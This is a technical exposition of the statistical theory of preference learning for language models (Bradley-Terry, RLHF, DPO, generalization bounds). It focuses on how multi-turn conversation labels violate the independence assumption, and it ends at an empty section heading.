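# Learning preferences from multi-turn dialogue when the feedback is not independent

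## Comparisons, conversations and the assumption of independence

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make between alternatives. Developers of language models rely on it heavily. A person (the rater) reads two candidate responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. After many such judgements, a training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of responses that raters prefer. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It depends on the fact that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

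Statisticians can calculate how much they can learn from such judgements, but the standard calculation assumes that each judgement is independent of the others. This assumption fails in a conversation because the response a rater picks at the first turn becomes part of what the rater reads at the second, the same person judges both, and developers may have retrained the model on earlier judgements before the conversation began. How much of the theory still holds depends on which steps of its proofs need independence and which need only a weaker condition that conversations can meet.

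### From a comparison to a loss function

A comparison consists of a context $x$ (a prompt, or a conversation so far), two candidate responses $y$ and $y'$, and a label $z$, which equals 1 if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 if the rater preferred $y'$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties the label to a hidden numerical quality, the reward $r(x,y)$:

$$P(z=1\mid x,y,y')=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

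Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better response has a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1, and an 88% chance if it is higher by 2. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so they stay the same if we add to every reward an amount that depends only on the context. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

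This restricts how people may choose. If raters prefer response A to B with probability 73%, and B to C with probability 73%, the model requires them to prefer A to C with probability 88%. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences fit the model exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every such triangle of responses. When the sums are not zero and no choice is close to certain, some error remains however large the network is. A dataset can have this problem without dependence between comparisons, and vice versa.

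To fit a reward function, the standard method is maximum likelihood: choose the function under which the labels that raters actually gave are most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximization into the minimization of an average loss. Writing $\Delta$ for the reward of the response that the rater chose minus the reward of the one that the rater rejected, the logistic loss of a comparison is

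$$\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)=\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when a reward function scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 lower. A function that scores all responses equally has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every comparison, so 0.69 is a useful baseline for judging whether a fitted function has learned anything.

A reward model is a network that serves as $r$. Developers usually add a small linear layer to a trained language model to convert its internal representation of the text into one number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They train the reward model on the logistic loss, then use its scores to improve the language model itself through reinforcement learning. If they train only the linear layer and keep the internal representation $\phi(x,y)$ fixed, then $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$,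 where $\eta$ is a vector of weights. The fit is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, skips the separate reward model. The derivation begins with the objective of the second stage, which is to find the policy $\pi$ (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that earns a high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes distance from the reference policy. The best policy has a closed form, $\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio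 of the policies, $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over all possible responses, but $Z(x)$ depends only on the context, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves the same logistic loss with log-ratios of policies in place of rewards, and a developer can minimize it directly over $\pi$. A statistical question about dependent comparisons is therefore the same for reward models and for DPO.

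### Labels for turns and verdicts on conversations

Let there be $n$ conversations of $T$ turns each, and so $N=nT$ comparisons. At turn $t$ of conversation $i$ the rater sees the context $x_{i,t}$, which is the whole dialogue up to that point, and two candidates $y_{i,t}$ and $y'_{i,t}$, and gives a label $z_{i,t}$. By convention the conversation goes on from the response that the rater chose. If $y^{*}_{i,t}$ is that response and $u_{i,t+1}$ the user's next message, then

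$$x_{i,t+1}=\big(x_{i,t},\;y^{*}_{i,t},\;u_{i,t+1}\big).$$

So the label helps determine the next context. According to Lambert, the usual practice in training is to unroll the conversation into separate prompts, one for each turn. The loss is then a sum of $N$ terms, with no record of which terms came from the same conversation.

The running example is a dataset of 1,000 conversations of 10 turns, with one comparison per turn, or 10,000 in total. The reward always lies between −1 and 1 and is linear in 50 features. This is a small number of features compared with the 4,096 dimensions of the representation inside LLaMA 7B, an open language model of modest size.

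Raters can also judge the conversation as a whole. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) study feedback in which a rater compares two complete conversations that start from the same prompt and says which went better. They argue against labelling single turns because a response's value may depend on what comes later. A chatbot that asks the user for details looks evasive beside one that answers at once, and only the rest of the exchange shows whether asking was better. In their tests, one language model taught a topic to another, and algorithms trained on whole-conversation preferences beat single-turn baselines, although those preferences came from a language model following written criteria, not from people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) treats it as established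 that training on next-turn rewards favours the immediate turn at the expense of the conversation.

A thousand conversations make 500 pairs, which yield 500 verdicts, whereas labelling each turn yielded 10,000 labels. If the opening prompts are independent and the model and raters stay the same throughout, the 500 verdicts are also independent and the textbook theory applies to them. However, *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) calls pairwise preferences over long conversations often impractical to collect. Turn-level labels are plentiful, but their dependence causes problems for the theory.

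### What independence buys

Observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when a single distribution generates all of them and knowing some does not help predict the others. For example, suppose that $m$ raters, drawn independently from a population, label the same pair, and that a fraction $p$ of the population's judgements favour the first response. The observed fraction then has variance $p(1-p)/m$, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets out. With $p$ at one half, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 labels and 0.5 for 10,000. The variance shrinks this fast because the raters' errors are independent and partly cancel, which would not happen if the errors were all in the same direction.

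A generalization bound extends this reasoning from one fraction to a model that training has selected from a large class. The population risk of a reward function is its expected loss on a new comparison. The excess risk is the amount by which that exceeds the lowest risk any predictor could reach. Wills and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the draw of $n$ i.i.d. comparisons, the excess risk of the fitted model is at most a sum of terms. Two of them reflect what the network and the Bradley-Terry form cannot represent. Another measures the richness of the class, through its Rademacher complexity (how well its members can fit random signs). The last is

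$$2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss. In the running example $M$ is $\log(1+e^{2})$, or 2.13. At 95% confidence the term comes to 0.06 if $n$ is 10,000 and to 0.18 if $n$ is 1,000. Against a loss of 0.69 for guessing, the second figure is a serious loss of precision, and it comes only from the decision about what to count as one observation.

Bounds of this sort are loose even when their assumptions hold. The same theorem converts excess risk into accuracy at predicting preferences, and an excess risk of 0.02 guarantees only that accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best possible. The bounds are more useful for showing how error scales with the amount of data, which dependence worsens, than for forecasting the error itself.

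The independence assumption varies in strength. Liu and colleagues observe that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) states two conditions: each label comes from an independent pair of trajectories, and, given the difference between the pair's features, the label follows the Bradley-Terry probability independently of everything else. Turns of one conversation violate the first condition but not necessarily the second, because a rater may judge the seventh turn purely on the text in front of them, however that text came about.

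### Coins that depend on earlier tosses

Suppose someone has two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 80% of the time. They toss the fair coin first, then use the biased coin after any toss that lands heads and the fair coin after any that lands tails. The tosses are dependent, because a head makes a head on the next toss more likely. The history of a toss is everything observed before it, here the earlier results, and it determines which coin is tossed.

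Subtracting the probability of heads for the coin in use from each result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) leaves a remainder that averages zero for both coins. With the biased coin, for example, the remainder is +0.2 in 80% of cases and −0.8 in 20%. A random term whose expected value given the history is zero is called a martingale difference. Such terms need not be independent, and in this example their spread depends on earlier tosses. But they are uncorrelated, because the earlier remainder is a known number by the time of a later toss, and a known number multiplied by something with mean zero has mean zero. The variance of their sum is therefore the sum of their variances, exactly as for independent terms.

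A forecaster's conditional risk is its expected loss on each toss given the earlier results, averaged over the tosses that occurred. Suppose a forecaster announces an 80% chance of heads before every toss, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Its expected loss is 0.92 when the fair coin is tossed and 0.50 when the biased one is. If the first four tosses happened to use the fair, biased, biased and fair coins, the conditional risk is 0.71. If the results had instead led to the fair coin three times and then the biased one, it would have been 0.81. The risk therefore depends on the sequence of results, whereas under i.i.d. sampling a forecaster has a single risk.

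Carrying this over to conversations takes some care about timing. Just before a label, the history includes the context and both candidates, because the rater has them on the screen. If $r$ is the true reward, and the rater's choice follows the Bradley-Terry model whatever happened earlier, then $z_{i,t}-\sigma\big(r(x_{i,t},y_{i,t})-r(x_{i,t},y'_{i,t})\big)$ is a martingale difference. For conditional risk the clock starts a moment sooner, at the end of the previous turn. Writing $H_{i,t}$ for the history at that moment and $\ell_{i,t}(r)$ for the loss of any reward function $r$ on the comparison that follows,

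$$\bar L_N(r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{i,t}(r)\mid H_{i,t}\big],$$

so that the expectation covers the user's next message and the two candidates as well as the label.

For any reward function fixed in advance, the loss at each turn minus its conditional expectation is again a martingale difference. In the running example, the loss lies between 0.13 and 2.13, a range of 2, so its standard deviation is at most 1. The average loss over the 10,000 comparisons therefore differs from the conditional risk by a random amount whose standard deviation is at most 0.01, even if the comparisons are dependent. But the trained reward function is not fixed in advance, because training uses the labels to choose it. A useful guarantee therefore has to hold for every function in the class at once, which is much harder to prove for dependent data. A low conditional risk on the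 recorded turns also does not guarantee a low risk in new conversations.

A rater's condition may also make labels dependent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress or fatigue shifts what raters reward. A tired rater's earlier labels would then help predict the next one even after accounting for the text, and the difference between the label and its Bradley-Terry probability would no longer average zero given the history. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it in preference data. If they are right, part of the error is a bias that more labels from equally tired people would not remove.

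Real preference datasets differ in whether their comparisons share a prompt or conversation. In data from Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models, almost every judgement of a given pair of models uses a different prompt, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) extracts 65,606 preference pairs from 26,621 conversations, an average of about 2.5 per conversation, though a rule rather than a rater decides which response counts as preferred.

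Whether 10,000 labels from 1,000 conversations are as informative as 10,000 labels from 10,000 separate prompts depends on how the turns in a conversation are linked. If the ten labels in each conversation of the running example were copies of one another, the effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would carry as much information) would be 1,000. If the turns were linked only by shared text, the noise in the labels would average out as it does for separate prompts, but ten contexts on one topic might still involve only a few of the 50 features.

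## The standard proof for independent comparisons

Suppose that the 10,000 comparisons in the running example came from 10,000 separate prompts, with a different rater for each. The usual proof of how close the fitted reward function would come to the true one has five steps. It uses empirical process theory, the branch of probability that studies how far sample averages are from their expected values for many functions at once.

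Write $w_i=(x_i,y_i,y'_i,z_i)$ for comparison $i$, $\ell_r(w_i)$ for the logistic loss of a reward function $r$ on it, and $\mathcal F$ for the class of reward functions from which training chooses. The average loss over the sample (the empirical loss) and the population risk, here called the population loss, are

$$\hat L_N(r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_r(w_i),\qquad L(r)=\mathbb E[\ell_r(w)].$$

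Training picks the function $\hat r$ in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest empirical loss. For simplicity, we assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that $\mathcal F$ contains the true reward $r^*$. The excess risk is then $L(\hat r)-L(r^*)$.

### Step 1: the empirical loss estimates the population loss

Adding and subtracting the two empirical losses gives

$$L(\hat r)-L(r^*)=\big[L(\hat r)-\hat L_N(\hat r)\big]+\big[\hat L_N(\hat r)-\hat L_N(r^*)\big]+\big[\hat L_N(r^*)-L(r^*)\big].$$

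The middle bracket is at most zero because no function in the class has a lower empirical loss than $\hat r$. The last bracket involves a single function that does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the average of $N$ independent terms, each with range $a$, lies within $a\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/(2N)}$ of its expected value. The loss in the running example has a range of 2, so this margin is 0.027 at 95% confidence.

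The first bracket is harder to bound because $\hat r$ depends on the sample, so the proof has to bound the gap between $L$ and $\hat L_N$ for every function in the class at once. For a class of $K$ functions, a union bound does this by allowing each function a failure probability of $\alpha/K$, which replaces $\log(2/\alpha)$ with $\log(2K/\alpha)$. With a thousand functions, the error rises only from 0.027 to 0.046. But a reward that is linear in 50 features has infinitely many possible weight vectors, so the proof needs another measure of class size.

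### Step 2: a second sample introduces random signs

Imagine a second sample $w'_1,\dots,w'_N$ from the same distribution, independent of the first. Nobody collects it. Its average loss has expected value $L(r)$, so it can stand in for the population loss:

$$\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\big(L(r)-\hat L_N(r)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell_r(w'_i)-\ell_r(w_i)\big).$$

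Now exchange $w_i$ and $w'_i$ for a single $i$. Both have the same distribution and neither has any connection with the other comparisons, so the exchange leaves all the probabilities as they were. Its only effect is to reverse the sign of term $i$. One can therefore toss a fair coin for each $i$ to decide whether to make the exchange, which multiplies the term by a random sign $s_i$, and the expected value on the right stays the same. Splitting the sum into its two halves then gives the symmetrization inequality

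$$\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\big(L(r)-\hat L_N(r)\big)\le 2\,\mathfrak R_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F),\qquad \mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,g(w_i),$$

where $\ell\circ\mathcal F$ is the class of losses $\ell_r$. The quantity $\mathfrak R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity. It is zero for a class with one function, because the signs average out. It is 1 for a class that can reproduce every pattern of signs exactly, and such a class would fit random labels as easily as real ones.

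Two more inequalities bound the complexity of the losses in terms of the complexity of the rewards. The slope of the logistic loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so the losses are no more complex than the reward differences (the contraction inequality). Each difference involves two rewards, so the class of differences has at most twice the complexity of $\mathcal F$. In their proof for DPO, Wills and colleagues multiply this 2 by the 2 from symmetrization and by another 2 because the gap occurs twice in step 1, which gives the coefficient of 8 on the Rademacher complexity in their bound. They do not evaluate the complexity itself, and they leave for future work the choice of network size that would give an explicit rate.

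For a linear reward the complexity is easy to calculate. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, so that the reward difference is $\eta^\top v_i$, and consider all weights $\eta$ for which its mean square is at most $\rho$. Rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1. The signed average $\frac1N\sum_i s_iv_i$ then has $d$ coordinates with variance $1/N$ each, so its length is about $\sqrt{d/N}$. The weights that fit the signs best point in the same direction and have length $\sqrt\rho$, which gives

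$$\mathfrak R_N\le\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,d}{N}}.$$

With $\rho=1$, the running example has a complexity of $\sqrt{50/10{,}000}$, or 0.07.

### Step 3: covering numbers bound the complexity

Neural networks do not allow such a direct calculation. The general method approximates an infinite class by a finite one. The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon,\mathcal G,\|\cdot\|)$ is the smallest $K$ for which there are functions $g_1,\dots,g_K$ such that

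$$\min_{k\le K}\|g-g_k\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G.$$

The logarithm of the covering number is the metric entropy. The distance between two functions can be their largest difference at any input or their root-mean-square difference on the sample, which gives a smaller covering number. If the weights and the feature vectors have length at most 1, a cover of the linear rewards with $d$ features needs at most $(1+2/\varepsilon)^d$ functions. For 50 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is about $10^{66}$, but the union bound depends only on its logarithm, which is about 152.

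Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, use the most direct covering argument. They cover the class at radius $1/N$, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each function in the cover, and add a small error for rounding every other function to its nearest neighbour in the cover. The same method gives a gap of 0.32 for the linear rewards of the running example. Part of this gap comes from the very fine cover, which adds a factor of about $\sqrt{\log N}$.

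Dudley's integral removes that factor by using a sequence of covers, each with half the radius of the one before. It reaches a function through a rough approximation followed by smaller and smaller corrections. There are many more possible corrections at the finer levels, but a small correction cannot correlate much with random signs, so the total stays under control:

$$\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G)\le\mathbb E\,\inf_{\delta\ge0}\left\{4\delta+\frac{12}{\sqrt N}\int_{\delta}^{D}\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon,\mathcal G,L_2(P_N))}\;d\varepsilon\right\}.$$

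Here $L_2(P_N)$ is the root-mean-square distance on the sample and $D$ is the largest root-mean-square value of any function in the class. For linear rewards, the integral is a constant times $\sqrt d$, so the formula recovers the order $\sqrt{d/N}$. Its constants are large, so it gives about 1.2 where the direct calculation gave 0.07. Dudley's integral is useful for finding how fast error falls in classes where a direct calculation isn't possible.

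Such classes often have entropy that grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$. For functions of $m$ variables with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), $p = m/\beta$. If $p < 2$, the integral converges and the complexity is of order $N^{-1/2}$. If $p > 2$, the integral diverges near zero, and the best $\delta$ gives the slower rate $N^{-1/p}$.

A related quantity, the bracketing number, uses a stricter form of approximation. A bracket is a pair of functions $l_k\le u_k$ with $\|u_k-l_k\|\le\varepsilon$, and it contains every function that lies between them. The bracketing number $\mathcal N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon,\mathcal G,\|\cdot\|)$ is the smallest number of brackets that together contain all of $\mathcal G$. The midpoints of the brackets form a cover of radius $\varepsilon/2$, so the bracketing number is at least as large as the covering number at that radius. Brackets make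 step 2, with its second sample and random signs, unnecessary. If $g$ lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$ on every possible comparison, its average lies between their averages, so an inequality for the finite list of fixed functions $l_k$ and $u_k$ controls the whole class.

### Step 4: a concentration inequality makes the bound hold with high probability

Steps 2 and 3 bound the expected size of the largest gap, but a developer has only one dataset and needs to know how far its gap might exceed that expected size. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any quantity computed from $N$ independent observations. If replacing one observation can change the quantity by at most $c$, the probability that the quantity exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2/(Nc^2))$. Replacing one comparison changes the average loss by at most $M/N$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. Wills and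 colleagues use this to get the last term of their bound, which came to 0.06 in the running example.

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the largest possible change, while Talagrand's also uses the variance. In the version that Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) prove in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, let every function in $\mathcal G$ have range $a$ and variance at most $v$. One choice of their free parameter gives, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$,

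$$\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big(\mathbb E[g(w)]-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g(w_i)\Big)\le4\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{2vx}{N}}+\frac{4ax}{3N}.$$

For 95% confidence, $x$ is 3. With $N=10{,}000$, the middle term is 0.024 when the variance is 1 and 0.0017 when the variance is 0.005. As Bartlett and colleagues point out, Talagrand's inequality gives no improvement over the whole class, because the class contains functions with large variance. It becomes useful once the proof can consider only functions close to the best one.

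### Step 5: localization gives the faster rate

The Rademacher complexity in step 2 is computed over every function in the class, including those so bad that training would almost never select them. According to Bartlett and colleagues, this is why a bound based on it cannot improve faster than $1/\sqrt N$. A better bound has to use the fact that the fitted function probably has a small error.

The property that makes this possible is a link between variance and excess risk. As a function of the reward difference $u$, the logistic loss has second derivative $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$. If all reward differences lie between $-b$ and $b$, this curvature is at least $\kappa=\sigma(b)\sigma(-b)$. Writing $\Delta_r$ for the reward difference under $r$, we get

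$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\ell_r-\ell_{r^*}\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_r-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big]\;\le\;\frac2\kappa\,\big(L(r)-L(r^*)\big).$$

The first inequality holds because the slope of the loss is at most 1, and the second because a curved function rises at least quadratically from its minimum. Wills and colleagues prove such a relation in both directions, but don't use it to localize their bound. In the running example, where $b=2$, the excess risk is between 0.05 and 0.125 times the mean squared error in the reward difference. A reward function with a small excess risk must therefore be close to $r^*$, and the sampling noise in the difference between their losses is also small. If $\mathcal F$ does not contain the true reward, a similar relation holds around the best function in the class if the class is convex, which is true of linear rewards with bounded weights but generally not of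 neural networks.

The local Rademacher complexity measures only the functions within a mean squared distance $\rho$ of the best one:

$$\psi(\rho)=\mathfrak R_N\big\{\ell_r-\ell_{r^*}:\;r\in\mathcal F,\;\mathbb E[(\Delta_r-\Delta_{r^*})^2]\le\rho\big\}.$$

For linear rewards, $\psi(\rho)$ is at most $\sqrt{\rho d/N}$, by the calculation in step 2. Setting the other constants to 1, suppose that $\hat r$ is within distance $\rho=1$ of $r^*$. The bound on its excess risk is then $\sqrt{1\times0.005}=0.071$. By the link just described, $\hat r$ must also lie within distance 0.071, where the complexity is smaller and the bound improves to $\sqrt{0.071\times0.005}=0.019$. Further rounds give 0.0097, 0.0070 and 0.0059, and the sequence settles at the local fixed point $\rho^*$, the positive solution of

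$$\psi(\rho^*)=\rho^*.$$

Bartlett and colleagues describe an earlier method by Koltchinskii and Panchenko that reaches its bound through repeated rounds of this kind. Later proofs solve for the fixed point directly. Bartlett and colleagues guarantee a single positive solution by adding to the class every function on the line segments that join its members to a chosen centre. The excess risk is then at most a constant times $\rho^*+x/N$, except with probability at most a constant times $e^{-x}$.

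For a linear reward with $d$ features, the fixed point is $d/N$. The running example therefore has a local rate of $50/10{,}000=0.005$, against a global rate of 0.07. Reaching 0.005 at the global rate would take 2 million comparisons. The local rate is also the right order of magnitude for the actual error, since the classical large-sample theory of maximum likelihood gives an expected excess risk of about $d/(2N)$, or 0.0025.

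The same calculation works when entropy grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p$ below 2. Dudley's integral now stops at $\sqrt\rho$, so $\psi(\rho)$ is of order $\rho^{(2-p)/4}N^{-1/2}$. Setting this equal to $\rho$ gives an excess risk of order

$$\rho^*\asymp N^{-2/(2+p)},$$

compared with $N^{-1/2}$ without localization. When $p=1$ and $N=10{,}000$, the two rates are 0.002 and 0.01 before constants. The advantage disappears as $p$ approaches 2.

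### Why the constant can grow exponentially with the reward range

The fast rate contains a factor of $1/\kappa$, and for the logistic loss

$$\frac1\kappa=\frac1{\sigma(b)\sigma(-b)}=2+e^{b}+e^{-b}.$$

This value is 9.5 when reward differences stay within 2, 150 when they reach 5, and 22,000 when they reach 10. At a difference of 10, raters choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at 12, about once in 160,000. A dataset of 10,000 labels would probably look the same at both differences. Quite different rewards can therefore give nearly identical losses, so the loss no longer indicates how far the fitted reward is from the true one. Part of this problem comes from measuring error in rewards, and likelihood arguments that measure error in the label probabilities can avoid that part.

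The published constants are large even for modest rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, prove a localized bound for a cautious variant of DPO. They first use labelled comparisons to construct a set of plausible rewards for each context. They do this with conformal prediction, which produces sets that contain the true value with a chosen frequency. In a second stage, they train the policy against the least favourable reward in each set. Their bound on the policy's shortfall includes a term of order $d/n_{\text{opt}}$, where $n_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of contexts in the second stage. They also show that no better dependence on $n_{\text{opt}}$ is possible for this method in the worst case.

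The constant in front of that term is at least 83,000 when reward differences stay within 2, and it grows like $e^{2b}$ for large $b$. The fixed-point condition also requires a radius of at least $1{,}024\,d/n_{\text{opt}}$ on a scale where 1 is the maximum, so with 50 features it is uninformative until there are more than 51,200 contexts. These figures result more from choices that simplify the proof than from the behaviour of the method, but they mean that a developer cannot use the theorem to decide how much data to collect.

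The contexts counted by $n_{\text{opt}}$ also have no labels, so the rate $d/n_{\text{opt}}$ does not describe how the bound changes with the number of human judgements. The labelled comparisons affect the bound through the sets of plausible rewards, and the error from these sets can remain however many unlabelled contexts there are.

### From linear rewards to deep networks

For a rate in human judgements, the natural starting point is Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They build on earlier work on bandits, problems in which an algorithm learns by trying options and observing the results. For a linear reward with bounded weights and features, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$, maximum likelihood satisfies

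$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big((\hat\eta-\eta^*)^\top v_i\big)^2\le C^2\,\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{N},$$

where $\eta^*$ is the vector of true weights. This is the same $d/N$ rate as in step 5, now for the squared error in the reward difference on the recorded comparisons. It comes to $0.0053\,C^2$ in the running example. Zhu and colleagues also prove it for judgements between two whole trajectories, in which case $N$ counts pairs of trajectories, however many steps each contains. Luo and colleagues credit Zhan, Uehara and others with extending the theory beyond linear rewards to general classes of functions.

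Luo and colleagues study deep networks. If the true reward has smoothness $\beta$ in $m$ input variables, their bound on the squared reward error falls as $N^{-\beta/(m+2\beta)}$, apart from logarithms. The exponent is half of what the localized formula gives for $p=m/\beta$, because their proof uses a single cover without localization. A large number of inputs slows the rate even more. LLaMA 7B's internal representation has 4,096 dimensions. With that many inputs and $\beta=1$, going from one comparison to 10,000 reduces the factor $N^{-\beta/(m+2\beta)}$ by only 0.2%. A useful guarantee for a language model would have to assume that the reward depends on its inputs in a much simpler way.

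An accurate average loss also does not guarantee an accurate reward for every response. Luo and colleagues give an example with four responses, one of which appears in only one comparison. Its reward remains uncertain however many times raters compare the other three, but this barely affects the average loss. They therefore assume that enough comparisons connect all the responses.

Their main addition is a margin condition, which describes how often raters face a close call. Let $q(x,y')$ be the probability that raters prefer the best response to context $x$ over another response $y'$. The condition requires

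$$\Pr_x\!\big(q(x,y')-\tfrac12\le t\big)\le c\,t^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)},\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

for every alternative $y'$ and every $t$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$, with larger $\gamma$ meaning fewer close calls. Under this condition, the regret (the average reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted function ranks highest) is at most a constant times the squared reward error raised to the power $1/(3-2\gamma)$. For a squared error of 0.01, this gives 0.22 without the condition, 0.10 for $\gamma=\tfrac12$, and close to 0.01 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The reason is that when the best response is far ahead, a somewhat inaccurate reward function still ranks it first.

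Clear preferences loosen the bound on the squared reward error, however. The bound has the smallest curvature $\kappa$ in its denominator, and large reward differences make $\kappa$ small. Decisive preferences can therefore make it harder to estimate how much better the best response is, while making that response easier to pick.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguous labels in a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons between two responses. They replaced the preference probabilities in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret rose as the share increased. They drew the prompts independently from a uniform distribution, so the simulation does not show what would happen if the comparisons came from shared conversations.

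### Where these proofs assume independence

These papers devote little space to the independence assumption. Wills and colleagues introduce their dataset as "i.i.d. samples from D", where D is the distribution of comparisons, and also assume that the two responses to a prompt are independent given the prompt. Zhu and colleagues write that each prompt "is first sampled from some fixed distribution". Luo and colleagues specify the distribution of a single comparison but not how comparisons relate to one another. Their proof then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the sum, and the standard form of that inequality requires independent terms.

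Liu and colleagues rely on independence in both stages of their method. They assume that the labelled comparisons used to calibrate the sets of plausible rewards are "i.i.d. draws from the target preference-unit distribution", and that the unlabelled contexts are also i.i.d. and independent of all the labelled data. In their main experiment with a language model, each context comes from a different prompt in Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt.

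## How turns of a conversation depend on one another

The ten turns of a conversation usually share a user and a topic, and each reply that the rater picks shapes the text that follows, so the comparisons are not the independent draws that the standard proof assumes. Some of these links affect only which comparisons raters see, while others do more damage because they affect how raters judge them. The two kinds differ in their effect on the label noise $\xi_{i,t}$, the gap between a label and its Bradley-Terry probability under the true reward. If the noise is still a martingale difference, with mean zero given the history, errors at different turns partly cancel. Separately, if whole conversations are independent of one another, a proof can treat each conversation as one observation.

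### Four kinds of dependence

Turns have a shared source when they are all affected by something that stays the same throughout, such as the topic, the user or the rater. A shared topic makes the comparisons resemble one another but does not affect the noise. For example, a rater's slip on one question about tax law does not help predict a slip on the next. A shared user does affect the noise if users have different tastes and the reward function gives everyone the same scores. A user's earlier labels then help predict the later ones, so the noise is no longer a martingale difference. Adding the user's identity to the inputs of the reward function would solve this. Only conversations with different users remain independent.

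Path dependence arises because the chosen response becomes part of the next context. The label at turn 3, for example, helps determine the text at turn 4. But that text is fixed by the time the rater judges turn 4, and if all raters have the same tastes and follow the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference in reward affects the odds. The noise is therefore still a martingale difference, meaning that its expected value is zero given everything that came before the label. This also holds when a user gives up after a bad reply, because although the number of turns then depends on earlier choices, the decision to continue comes before the next label. Separate conversations stay independent because nothing passes between them.

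In adaptive collection, developers retrain the model on earlier labels and use the new version to write later candidates. Careless labels in the first week can change what raters see in the second, so conversations from different weeks are no longer independent. Conversations from the same week are independent given that week's model, if nothing else links them. The noise is still a martingale difference, since both candidates are on the screen before the rater chooses.

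Labels have memory when earlier judgements, or the work of judging, change how a person judges now. The rater may be tired, may anchor on a previous choice, or may want something different by turn 8. Earlier turns then help predict the noise in later labels. Some changes in preference are harmless because the context explains them. For example, a user who has just received a summary may want details next, and a reward function that takes the whole context as input can learn this. Fatigue doesn't show in the context this way, and it can last into the rater's next conversation.

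| Kind of dependence | Is the label noise a martingale difference? | Are separate conversations independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared source | Yes for a shared topic; no if users differ and the reward ignores them | Yes if each has its own user, rater and topic |
| Path dependence | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive collection | Yes | No, except within a batch, given the model in use |
| Memory in the labels | No, unless the reward's inputs include what the rater carries over | Only if nothing carries over to the next conversation |

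### Users who want different things

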